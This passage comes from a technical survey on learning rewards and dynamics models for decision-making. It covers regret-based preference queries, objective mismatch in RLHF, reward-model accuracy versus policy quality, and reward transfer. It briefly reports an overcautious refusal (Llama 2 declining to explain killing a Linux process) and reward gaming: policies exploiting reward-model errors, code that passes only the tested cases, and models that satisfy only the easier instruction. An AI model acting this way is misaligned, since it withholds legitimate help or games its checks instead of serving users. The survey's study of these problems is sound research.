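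Other research finds that a much better estimate of the reward need not lead to much better behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) improves information-based queries by generating new environments for them. With ten simulated users, its error in the reward was 84% lower than the best earlier method's in a gridworld and 97% lower on street maps. The share of correct actions rose by only 5 percentage points in the gridworld and 1 point on the street maps. On the street maps, that share was already about 90% before the first query, so there was little room to improve.

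*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one reason for the difference. A system that chooses questions to gain information about the reward may query the exact value of a state even when it already has enough information to avoid that state.

### When the two aims coincide

Regret-based queries have an advantage only if many different weights lead to the same decision. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, show what happens if this is not so. Suppose the possible outcomes are all vectors of length 1 with no negative entries. For true weights u, also of length 1, the best outcome is u itself, with a value of 1. A system that estimates û chooses û and gets ⟨û, u⟩. Its regret is

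1 − ⟨û, u⟩ = ½ ‖û − u‖²

Minimizing regret is then the same as learning the weights.

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted to learn weights they could reuse when the available transplant policies changed, so they measured success by the error in the weights. In simulations with six attributes, their method needed fewer queries than minimax regret to reach a given accuracy. Choosing queries by regret did better when Wilde and colleagues judged methods by behaviour.

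Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let designers specify which differences between rewards matter. A designer supplies a function f(R, R′) that is high when two rewards agree in the relevant way, for instance by ranking trajectories alike. Ideally, queries would maximize the agreement between the learned and the true reward. Since the true reward is unknown, the method draws both rewards from its current beliefs and chooses the query after which

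the average of f(R_w, R_w′) over possible w and w′

is expected to be highest. Here w′ stands in for the true weights.

If f is the negative of decision regret, this becomes a version of posterior expected regret. In the three-plan example, its value before any query is 0.24 rather than 0.16, because the system chooses a plan for a randomly drawn p instead of the plan that is best on average.

Ellis and colleagues tested three other choices of f on synthetic data, a simulated feeding robot and comments from Reddit. In each test, the queries came from one setting and the reward had to work in another, such as a different robot arm. All the versions they tested learned rewards that agreed better with the true reward than those learned with the information rule, by up to 85%. Their experiments did not include the maximum-regret rule or measure decision regret, so they show that targeting a chosen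 kind of agreement helps, but not which target leads to the best decisions.

Preference questions can also be chosen for their information gain about the quantity that determines a decision. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare possible outcomes for patients. The system selects the comparisons that provide the most information about the proportion of similar patients for whom the treatment gives the preferred outcome. This proportion determines both the best treatment policy and its regret, so the system skips comparisons about preferences that don't affect it.

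### Planning for every candidate

Calculating maximum regret requires finding the best behaviour for each reward considered. For the driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues sampled 200 weight vectors and planned a path for each in advance. Their optimizer sometimes returned a poor path, so they also searched a stored collection for a better one. The sample may miss the reward under which a path does worst, so the true maximum regret can be higher than the calculated one.

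An information rule needs no planner because it can compare arbitrary trajectories, but it must calculate how each possible answer would change the system's beliefs. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out that the maximum-regret rule avoids this calculation and takes less computation if the best trajectories are available.

Planning is the larger burden when a single policy takes days to train. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) avoid it by asking about imagined trajectories, each a list of feature totals, such as a pandemic with few critical cases and a long, strict lockdown. For each pair, the system finds the largest and smallest difference in value that the weights not yet ruled out allow. Among pairs where either trajectory could be better, it asks about the one with the widest gap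 between these two extremes.

This rule takes the size of a disagreement into account, but the trajectories may be bad or even impossible. A large disagreement about two terrible outcomes can therefore lead to a query whose answer doesn't affect the best policy. The evaluation measured how well the learned reward ranked trajectories, because training policies to measure regret would have taken too much computation.

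*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reduces the computation needed, by approximating the uncertainty about how valuable each action is. In a simulated moon landing, the system chose the situations in which an expert would demonstrate. An information rule and a rule that targets the risk of high regret both did substantially better than random selection.

### Wrong answers

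The calculations for the three plans assumed that people answer correctly. If people choose with logistic noise, a person with p = 0.3 answers "A" to "A or B?" about 40% of the time. A system that treated this answer as certain would rule out every p below 0.5, choose A, and calculate a maximum regret of 0.1. The actual regret would be 0.4, and the system would have permanently ruled out the true p.

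One remedy is to allow for some error in each answer, as Zilberstein and colleagues do in analysing noise. The answer "A" then shows only that A is no more than a fixed tolerance worse than B. To keep p = 0.3 in the set, the tolerance must be at least 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.4, the answer leaves p anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The system avoids the mistake, but the best single plan still has a maximum regret of 0.4, so the query has not reduced the worst-case regret.

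Probabilities make better use of uncertain answers, but a rule that looks only one query ahead can then miss useful questions. Suppose p is uniform and the system accounts for the logistic noise. If the person answers "B" to "A or B?", the expected value of B rises from 0.5 to about 0.58, still below C's 0.6. If the person answers "A", the same happens to A. The system would choose C either way, so the expected regret stays at 0.16, and a system that asks only when one answer is expected to reduce regret would not ask. Yet after two answers of "B", the expected value of B is about 0.65, and the system would choose B instead of C.

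A system using an information rule would ask the question, because even one answer shifts its beliefs a little. A system using Wilde and colleagues' rule would ask it too, because that rule scores how strongly two rewards disagree, not how much regret the answer removes. Planning several queries ahead would solve the problem directly, but Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best adaptive sequence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) handles a simpler version in which the system fixes a set of queries in advance and then minimizes the worst-case regret of its recommendation.

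Asking as few queries as possible can also make errors in the answers more harmful. Zilberstein and colleagues tested a method that uses close to the theoretical minimum number of queries, and it was the most sensitive to noise. Their own method needed about as many queries but had 30% less error when answers were noisy.

### When the true reward is not in the set

Taking a maximum or average over possible rewards does not protect against a reward that the system has left out. The person with p = 0.3 from earlier also values comfort, which only plan C offers. They choose B over A, and C over B. A system that models only speed and safety infers that p lies between 0.4 and 0.5. If plan D, with 0.8 on speed and 0.5 on safety, is also available, it is the best plan for every p in that range, so the system chooses D and calculates a maximum regret of zero. But D is worth 0.59 to this person and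 C is worth more than 0.7, so the true regret is more than 0.11.

Asking "C or D?" would expose the error, since no remaining value of p fits the answer "C". A system that chooses queries by regret would not ask this question, because it calculates that no regret remains.

Beliefs that are merely concentrated in the wrong place cause a milder problem. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that start from a person's demonstrations and then ask preference queries. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot then starts with a wrong belief about how much that distance matters and spends its early queries correcting it.

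Their method identifies the features that the demonstrator neglected and discards what the robot had inferred about them, so that queries chosen for their information concentrate on those features. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, telling people which features to attend to also helped. The method sets the weights of features it classifies as irrelevant close to zero, so if it classifies a feature wrongly, few queries will test that feature.

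Researchers can check the learned weights with queries that were not chosen for their effect on regret. Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare outcomes of a heart transplant system, such as the years of life gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. After about 40 queries each, the participants answered ten more, selected at random. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% after excluding comparisons that the participant had said were too close to call.

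The remaining errors could come from inconsistent answers or from values that no weighted sum can express. Thirteen participants had explained their choices in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations to language models, which could take such values into account. The best language model predicted 79.2% of their answers, against 82.3% for the weighted sum, so there was no evidence from this test that a more flexible model would do better.

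## Can people judge the finished behaviour instead of the reward model?

A learned reward that predicts people's answers well may still lead to bad decisions. A more direct test is to train a policy with the reward and judge what the policy does. Researchers who learn dynamics models have always been able to run this kind of test, and they found that an accurate model can still lead to poor control.

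### Accurate models, poor control

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *objective mismatch* for optimizing one quantity in the hope that another will improve. In the paper's setting, an agent fits a dynamics model without using the reward, by choosing the parameters that make the observed next states most probable (maximum likelihood). A controller then uses the model to find actions with a high reward.

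One study compared likelihood with the controller's reward for 1,000 models of a pole balancing on a cart and 2,400 models of a running robot. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states and actions.

They also damaged a good model on purpose. A search algorithm changed the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller's reward as low as possible without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The same search would be a crude form of decision-focused learning if it tried to raise the reward instead. It would try small changes to the model, run the controller, and keep the changes that raise the reward. It would need only the total reward of each run from the environment.

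### What carries over to learned rewards

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way to train chatbots with a reward learned from comparisons. A mismatch can arise between any two parts of RLHF: the reward model, the chatbot's training, and the separate tests that evaluate the result. For example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Lambert and Calandra attribute such habits to reward models that overvalue certain phrases, which training then exploits.

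Reward models have the same gap between separately trained parts as dynamics models. Most of the remedies don't carry over, because they rely on a true reward from the environment, as Lambert and Calandra point out. The search that damaged the cart model could check every change against the cart's reward. For a chatbot, developers have benchmark results, human ratings and evaluations by other language models, and nobody has established which of these is the final score. Direct preference optimization closes one gap by making the policy and the reward model the same network, but developers still have to choose the preference data and the evaluation.

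### How a small error becomes a large regret

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Lambert and Calandra put the usual maximum at 60 to 75%. Such measures are limited because low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper.

Training averages the reward model's errors over the behaviour in the data, but a planner picks whatever behaviour has the highest learned reward, so a single large overestimate can determine its choice.

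In the three-plan example with p = 0.3, plans A, B and C are worth 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. Suppose another plan, E, is worth 0 and appears in one of every 1,000 records, while the other three are equally common. A learned reward gives A, B and C their exact values but gives E 0.8. Its average error is 0.0008, and it ranks more than 99% of random pairs of different plans correctly. But a planner that uses it always chooses E, with a regret of 0.7.

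An average error below 0.0007 would rule out this mistake, because E looks best only if the learned values are off by at least 0.7 in total. So a low enough error guarantees good decisions when the data include every possible behaviour, but the rarer a behaviour is, the lower the error has to be. A language model can also produce countless answers that no dataset contains.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each, and optimized a policy for each one. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards. For each of the 90 pairs, they compared the learned reward's accuracy with the share of the possible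 improvement that its policy achieved.

The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks one of several answers, and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Policies optimized for equally accurate reward models could still differ considerably. For mathematics prompts, accuracy barely predicted the reinforcement learning results, with a correlation of 0.15.

If the errors in a learned reward were purely random, optimizing it would waste effort but do no harm. Suppose the learned score is the true value plus independent noise, with the value and the noise both normally distributed. The formula that Wen and colleagues derive for this case implies that half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in true value when accuracy is 75%, and about a tenth when it is 60%. That share is never negative. In one of their tests, the true reward hardly fell as optimization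 became stronger, but in another with similar accuracies, it fell for nearly all the learned rewards. Such a fall requires errors like the one for plan E, which are largest where the optimizer ends up.

### Which reward models produce good policies?

Most language models learn from a reward by policy gradient, which makes answers more likely if they score above the policy's current average. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the scores' variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

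They tested this with six reward models and a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the true reward. One ranked every pair correctly but gave all answers similar scores, and it led to slower improvement than less accurate models did. The table gives the correlation of each property with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
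|---|---|
| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a dataset | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative figures don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to separate accuracy from variance. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, so no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy.

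For a planner that always finds the best decision, only how the reward model ranks the options matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. The gaps between its scores also matter when training is gradual. A decision loss would account for this if the loop included the training procedure that developers later use.

Some errors even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple kind of policy in which each answer's score inside the model (its logit) grows at a rate of

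probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the rates are 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best answer and 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy soon gives almost only the mediocre answer, and may take a very long time to switch to the best one. If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer gains probability, and the policy learns to give it without first settling on the mediocre one.

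This analysis suggests a better measure of accuracy. A wrong ranking probably does no harm if the answer that people rejected still scores below the policy's average, because the policy won't move towards it. Shang and colleagues therefore leave such errors out of their accuracy measure. With 13 reward models and four language models, this measure usually predicted how much the policy improved better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

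Judges with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that act as judges and scored similarly on three reward-model benchmarks. It reports that when each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

The length of training also affects which judge works better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a specially trained judge that reasons before its verdict produced a better policy than an off-the-shelf judge of the same size early in training, but not later. The policy it supervised peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, by which point the policy supervised by the off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

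Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual people's criteria, reports a much higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks. The alternative is to compare reward models by decisions, using the policies they produce, as *EnGRICH* (2026) does. It trains one policy for 100 steps with each of four reward models, keeps everything else the same, and scores the results with evaluators not used in training. The value of this comparison depends on the evaluators.

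### Substitutes for a final score

In simulations, the evaluator is usually a *gold* reward model, which researchers treat as the true reward. Wen, Razin, Shang and their colleagues all use one. It lets them calculate how much a policy loses, but it measures agreement with another network. If the learned reward and the gold model share a mistake, such as overvaluing long answers, a policy that exploits the mistake gets credit for it. This is a particular concern in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where all ten reward models started from the same language model and differed only in their flipped labels. Shang and colleagues checked their results with a different gold model and with a language model as judge, and found similar trends.

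People can rate the outputs directly. In the most popular version, described by Lambert and Calandra, raters compare a chatbot's answers with those of other leading models, and the score is how often they prefer the chatbot's. Lambert and Calandra warn that developers can choose prompts that favour their own model and often don't publish those prompts. The score measures raters' approval, so training on it favours anything that impresses them, whether or not it helps the user.

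Judging finished behaviour solves one of the earlier problems, because someone who wrongly believes that a robot can pass through walls can see that it stayed where it was. But a few runs may not reveal a risk. If a plan causes an accident in 1% of runs, a person who watches ten runs has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Wen and colleagues also point out that each reward model needs its own optimization run, and that a bad result doesn't show whether the reward or the optimization was at fault.

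For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing a mathematical result with an answer key or running tests on code. The outcome is then recorded, as a trip's duration is, and one can calculate a decision loss against it. But the check covers only part of what people want. Shang and colleagues note that mathematical rewards usually don't cover the intermediate steps and can be based on a misread answer, and that software tests are always incomplete. A policy can therefore earn full reward for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, or for code that works only on the tested cases.

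Even when a check is correct, the way it awards points can lead a policy to learn the wrong behaviour. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions in every answer. When each instruction earned half a point, the model sometimes learned to follow only the easier one, but it was able to learn both when it earned points only for following both. In other cases, partial credit worked better.

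The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends learned rewards for open-ended answers because such answers have no ground-truth signal. Checkable tasks therefore don't cover the preferences that made a learned reward necessary.

### Training a reward through its policy

Two-level training does the evaluation while the reward model is being trained, rather than after it is finished, as in the approaches so far. An inner level learns a policy or value function from the current reward, and an outer level adjusts the reward according to how well the result agrees with people's preferences.

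Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, do this with a Q-function, which estimates the return that follows from taking an action in a state. Each update of the reward works as follows:

1. A copy of the Q-function takes one training step with the current reward.
2. The copy predicts which of two behaviour segments a person would prefer, by comparing its values for the first state and action of each.
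3. The method compares the predictions with the preference labels and works out how a change in the reward would have improved them.
4. It changes the reward accordingly, and the real Q-function and policy then learn from the new reward.

Step 3 uses the chain rule to raise an action's reward if a higher Q-value for that action would have made the predictions more accurate. The ordinary preference loss also continues to train the reward model.

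On simulated robot tasks, the method did better than earlier ones when labels were scarce, but its advantage shrank as the number of labels grew from 100 to 2,000. The labels came from a program with access to the true reward, so the experiments don't show how the method handles human mistakes. Both losses use the same labelled comparisons, so testing the Q-function on comparisons that the reward had not been fitted to would be a stricter check.

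Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, use the policy itself. Their outer level chooses the reward R̂ that maximizes

the average of log P(the person's answer | R̂), over pairs of trajectories from the best policy under R̂

Changing R̂ alters this average by changing both the prediction for any given pair and which pairs come up, because a different reward leads to a different policy. The usual procedure collects new comparisons from the current policy but ignores the second effect when it updates the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate this second effect as Wang and colleagues did for learned dynamics, using the fact that the gradient is zero at the best policy. In robot simulations, their method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. Simulated teachers, designed to make some mistakes and be somewhat short-sighted, judged the comparisons.

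Later papers keep this structure. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) tests a version in which the inner policy keeps some randomness. A program with access to the true return provides 500 answers per run. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) trains a reward model through the policies it produces on a series of tasks, then freezes the model and uses it to train a policy for a new task.

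### Is this a decision loss?

These methods include the optimizer in the training loop and score the learned reward against people's answers rather than against itself. But the outer level still measures how well the system predicts people's judgments, which it can do without behaving well.

In the three-plan example, the best policy under an estimate of p = 0.7 always chooses plan A, so every pair in the outer objective of Chakraborty and colleagues consists of A and A. The person has no preference, the model predicts 50%, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With the correct estimate of 0.3, every pair consists of B and B, and the loss is still 0.69, even though regret has fallen from 0.4 to zero. In practice, policies vary their behaviour during training, so the pairs differ and the loss can provide a signal for training the reward model, but it still doesn't measure how good the behaviour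 is.

The general framework in *PARL* does allow a true decision loss, because its outer level can average any score of the policy's trajectories. If people give each trajectory a score that doesn't depend on R̂, the outer level becomes the policy's average score. Maximizing it minimizes decision regret as measured by those scores instead of the true reward.

People would have to judge the finished behaviour again whenever the policy changed. To save effort, designers could train a model to imitate those judgments, but that model would be another learned reward, and the policy could exploit its errors too.

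Even with unlimited judgments, a system trained on them would learn the judges' mistakes as well as what they want. Suppose the person with p = 0.3 again overestimates plan A's safety, this time putting it at 0.6 instead of 0. They value A at 0.72 and B at 0.7, so a system trained perfectly on their judgments chooses A. Its judged regret is zero, but its true regret is 0.4.

If the judges rate every policy within ε of its true value, the policy they rate highest has a true regret of at most 2ε. A small average error isn't enough for this guarantee, because training may find a policy that they greatly overrate.

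More judges help only with some kinds of error. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M judges who each compare the system's behaviour with a reference in K episodes. Each judge's probability of preferring the system's behaviour may differ from the ideal one by a total of at most ω over all episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm has a regret of

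√(K/M) + ω

and they prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. Suppose the judges' probabilities are off by 0.02 in each of 10,000 episodes, so that ω is 200. Going from one judge to 100 reduces the first term from 100 to 10, because random differences between answers average out. The 200 remains, since all the judges may be wrong in the same direction.

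The learner also needs to weight the answers properly. Shi and colleagues show that if it pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased, its regret can be of order ω√K, up to a maximum of order K. In this example the worst case is of order K, so the learner could keep losing a constant amount per episode.

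## Does a reward learned for one set of decisions work for another?

People seldom learn a reward to make just one decision. A robot that learned its reward in a simulator has to use it in a real kitchen, and a planner that learned a driver's preferences in one city may have to plan routes in another. A decision loss does little to ensure that the reward works in the new setting, because the loss ignores everything about the reward that doesn't change the training decisions.

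In the three-plan example, where the true p is 0.3, estimates of 0.1 and 0.39 both have no regret because both lead to plan B. Now suppose the choice is between B and a new plan F, which scores 1 on speed and 0.8 on safety. With an estimate of 0.1, the system values B at 0.90 and F at 0.82, so it chooses B. To the person, B is worth 0.70 and F is worth 0.86, so the regret is 0.16. With an estimate of 0.39, the system chooses F and has no regret. F beats B only if p is above 1/6. Training on the old plans cannot distinguish the two estimates because no choice among A, B and C depends on whether p is above or below 1/6.

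*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* measures how well a dataset serves a particular use. It defines a loss for each use and calculates the smallest achievable worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data. For planning, this is the minimax regret in the environment where the system will act. Once the person has chosen B from the first three plans, p lies between 0 and 0.4. The minimax regret is then zero for another choice among those plans. For a choice between B and F, it is 0.2, because picking B could lose up to 0.28 and picking F could lose up to 0.2.

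### Rewards with the same best policies

Some differences between rewards, such as their scale, never matter. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is also harmless. Let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. Choose any function Φ of the state that is zero in terminal states, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

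Along a trajectory, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no policy can change it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the much larger set of changes that preserve the best policies in one environment. R′ has the same best policies as R if some function Ψ satisfies

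average of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R. Ψ is then the value function under R′. The condition keeps the optimal actions on top but puts no limit on how bad the others are. For example, the true values of A, B and C are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. Values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 would also make B the best plan. But if B became unavailable, they would lead to A instead of C, a regret of 0.3. Scaling and shaping can't cause this mistake, because they preserve the order of all policies, not only the best ones.

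Shaping can still do harm if the learned reward ignores the next state. Suppose a van at a junction can turn north to a depot, where a delivery earns 5, or south to a shop, where a delivery earns 3. A reward of 5 for turning north, 3 for turning south and nothing for the delivery is a shaped version of the true reward, and it gives both routes the right totals. Then a diversion swaps the destinations. The van should now turn south, but the shaped reward still gives 5 for turning north, so the van goes to the shop and earns 3 instead of 5. A reward that depended on the next state would have given 5 for the road to the depot and 3 for the road to the shop, even after the swap.

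The optimal advantage, which regret judgments can reveal, is a shaped reward of this kind. Its potential is the value function:

Q(s, a) − V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · (average of V(s′)) − V(s)

Planning with advantages may therefore fail in an environment whose dynamics differ from those of the one where people made their judgments.

### What unlimited data would leave open

A reward is partially identifiable if several rewards fit the data, no matter how much data there is. The next table lists some results that Skalse and colleagues prove. "Redistribution" means moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average.

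| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Action frequencies of a noisy demonstrator in every state | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards that no trajectory can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |

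The last three rows assume that people's errors follow a known formula, so that their frequency reveals the size of the differences.

Redistribution leaves an action's average reward unchanged in the training environment but can change it in another. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability in training, and the true reward is 0 in both cases. A learned reward of 100 for X and −100 for Y has the same average. If the probability of X is 0.6 in the new environment, the learned average becomes 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that the average can take any value for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. Data that cannot rule out redistribution, including optimal behaviour, therefore cannot guarantee by themselves that a learned reward will work in a new environment.

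This result requires a reward that depends on the next state. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, redistribution is impossible, but shaping is still possible. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that noisily optimal behaviour in one fixed environment determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in states the demonstrator never visits.

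Behaviour in a second environment can remove the remaining ambiguity. After the diversion, a driver who wants the larger delivery turns south, which the shaped reward cannot explain. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which the behaviour of experts who share a reward, observed in at least two sufficiently different environments, determines that reward up to a constant. Finite data can't determine it this exactly, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the policy planned with the learned reward achieve a return within ε of the best in every environment of a given set.

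### Dynamics models that work for only one reward

Decision-focused dynamics models have the same weakness with the roles reversed. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) considers hospitals that treat the same disease but have different priorities. One may care most about shrinking a tumour, while a palliative ward cares more about side effects. The reward is a weighted sum of known components, with weights w that add up to 1. An ordinary decision loss selects the dynamics model that leads to the highest return for one set of weights, w̄. Several models may lead to equally high returns under w̄ but very different returns under other weights.

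Sharma and colleagues train on a range of rewards instead. Let J(θ, w) be the true return, under weights w, of the policy that looks best for those weights in the model with parameters θ. Their method maximizes

the average of J(θ, w) over the range of w, subject to J(θ, w̄) ≥ δ

The constraint protects performance under the original reward. Designers supply the reward components and the range of weights.

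In the simplest test, an agent moves 1.5 units per step in one direction and 5 in the other, but the model must use one step size for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so training with the ordinary decision loss gives a step size near 1.5. A second reward component adds a cliff in the other direction. An agent that plans with this model can go over the edge because its steps there are actually 5 units long.

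In a chemotherapy simulator, all the dynamics models were linear. The training reward put a weight of 0.75 on shrinking the tumour, and the test rewards used weights from 0.5 to 1. With four to six doses, the robust model's policies reduced tumour diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the ordinary decision-focused model. With more doses, both reduced it by about 50%. Even without the constraint, the robust model kept 95% of the decision-focused model's return under the training reward. Both models predicted the next drug concentration poorly, with typical errors of 1.7 and 3.9, compared with 0.14 for the two-stage model.

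The same pattern appeared in records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, where returns were estimated by off-policy evaluation. The decision-focused model did much worse when the reward changed from blood pressure and kidney function to oxygen and consciousness, and the robust model transferred best.

The theory adds little to these results. For the training reward, Sharma and colleagues bound the error in the model's action values by ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the model's largest one-step error. For other rewards, their bound for the ordinary decision-focused model is γ · r_max/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9, that is 90 times r_max, but two action values can never differ by more than 10 times r_max anyway. The robust model's bound is ε_w/(1 − γ) for each w, but the theorem doesn't show that training makes ε_w small. The same bound holds for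 the ordinary model with its own ε_w.

Designers can apply the same idea to a learned reward by requiring good decisions in many environments. But Sharma and colleagues can score every policy because they know every reward in their range. Designers who are learning a reward need new demonstrations or answers for each new environment.

### Learning the reward and the dynamics together

A decision loss for dynamics requires a reward, and most inverse reinforcement learning methods require a dynamics model to plan with. If a system learns both, an error in one can hide an error in the other.

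Suppose a drug prevents a relapse with probability q, a patient values avoiding a relapse at v, and the side effects do harm of 1 on the same scale. The patient should take the drug if q · v is above 1. The true values are q = 0.2 and v = 10. A system that has learned q = 0.8 and v = 2.5 gets the same product, 2, and makes the same decision. A second drug has the same side effects and a known success probability of 0.3. It is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to the patient, but the system values it at 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 and rejects it.

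Medical records would reveal the error, though more decisions about the first drug would not. The records show that q is 0.2, so a patient who knows this and takes the drug must have a v above 5, which is enough to get the second decision right. Outcome records can thus correct the dynamics without any reward, but behaviour can correct the reward only when combined with some account of the dynamics.

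That account must describe what the person believed. If the patient thought the first drug worked 80% of the time, taking it implies only that v is above 1.25. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, therefore estimate the reward, the demonstrator's believed dynamics and the real dynamics together. Apart from the starting states, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

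Σ log π(a | s; reward, believed dynamics) + Σ log P(s′ | s, a; real dynamics)

Recorded transitions determine the real dynamics through the second sum. The first sum depends on both the reward and the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, so different combinations of the two can explain the same actions. If the demonstrator's beliefs are correct, both sums share the same dynamics, and the actions also carry information about unrecorded transitions. For instance, an expert may never take a short cut because they know it is often blocked. Herman and colleagues report more accurate rewards and transition models on a synthetic problem and a transfer task.

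*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014) avoids estimating the dynamics by placing a prior on value functions instead of rewards. But a value function depends on the dynamics of its environment, so it can't be reused directly in another.

Using the learned reward to score the dynamics model would not solve the problem, since a constant reward gives every dynamics model zero regret. It might be safer to train the dynamics model for all the rewards that still fit the person's behaviour, much as Sharma and colleagues do for a range of weights. They leave the task of learning those weights from data to future work.

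How a system combines the two environments also affects its errors. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using demonstrations from one environment to plan in another. The sequential method learns the reward first and then plans with it, so any leftover fitting error directly affects the new plan. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the main effect of that error.

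In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 2,500 episodes of demonstrations, coupling reduced the mean squared error in the new environment's state values from 83 to 7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. To resolve the ambiguity of the reward, both methods assume that the reward for giving no treatment is known in every state. If that assumption is wrong, more data will lead both methods to the same wrong reward.

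### When decisions determine the prediction

Xu and colleagues give an example in which many predictions minimize the SPO+ loss. A system chooses a number between −½ and ½ and incurs a cost per unit that is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, so the best choice is always −½. Every prediction of 1 or more minimizes the loss, which means that predicting a million gives the same loss as predicting the true average of 1.5. If the costs were uniformly distributed between −2 and 5 instead, the average would still be 1.5, but it would be the only prediction that minimizes the loss.

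Their theorem covers cost distributions that are symmetric about their mean. The mean is the only minimizer, apart from components that cannot affect any decision, if and only if for every possible shift Δ there is a positive probability that the best decision for cost c is no longer best for c + 2Δ. The costs therefore have to vary enough to cross the boundaries between decisions. In the first example, the best choice changes at zero, and the costs stay too far from zero to cross it.

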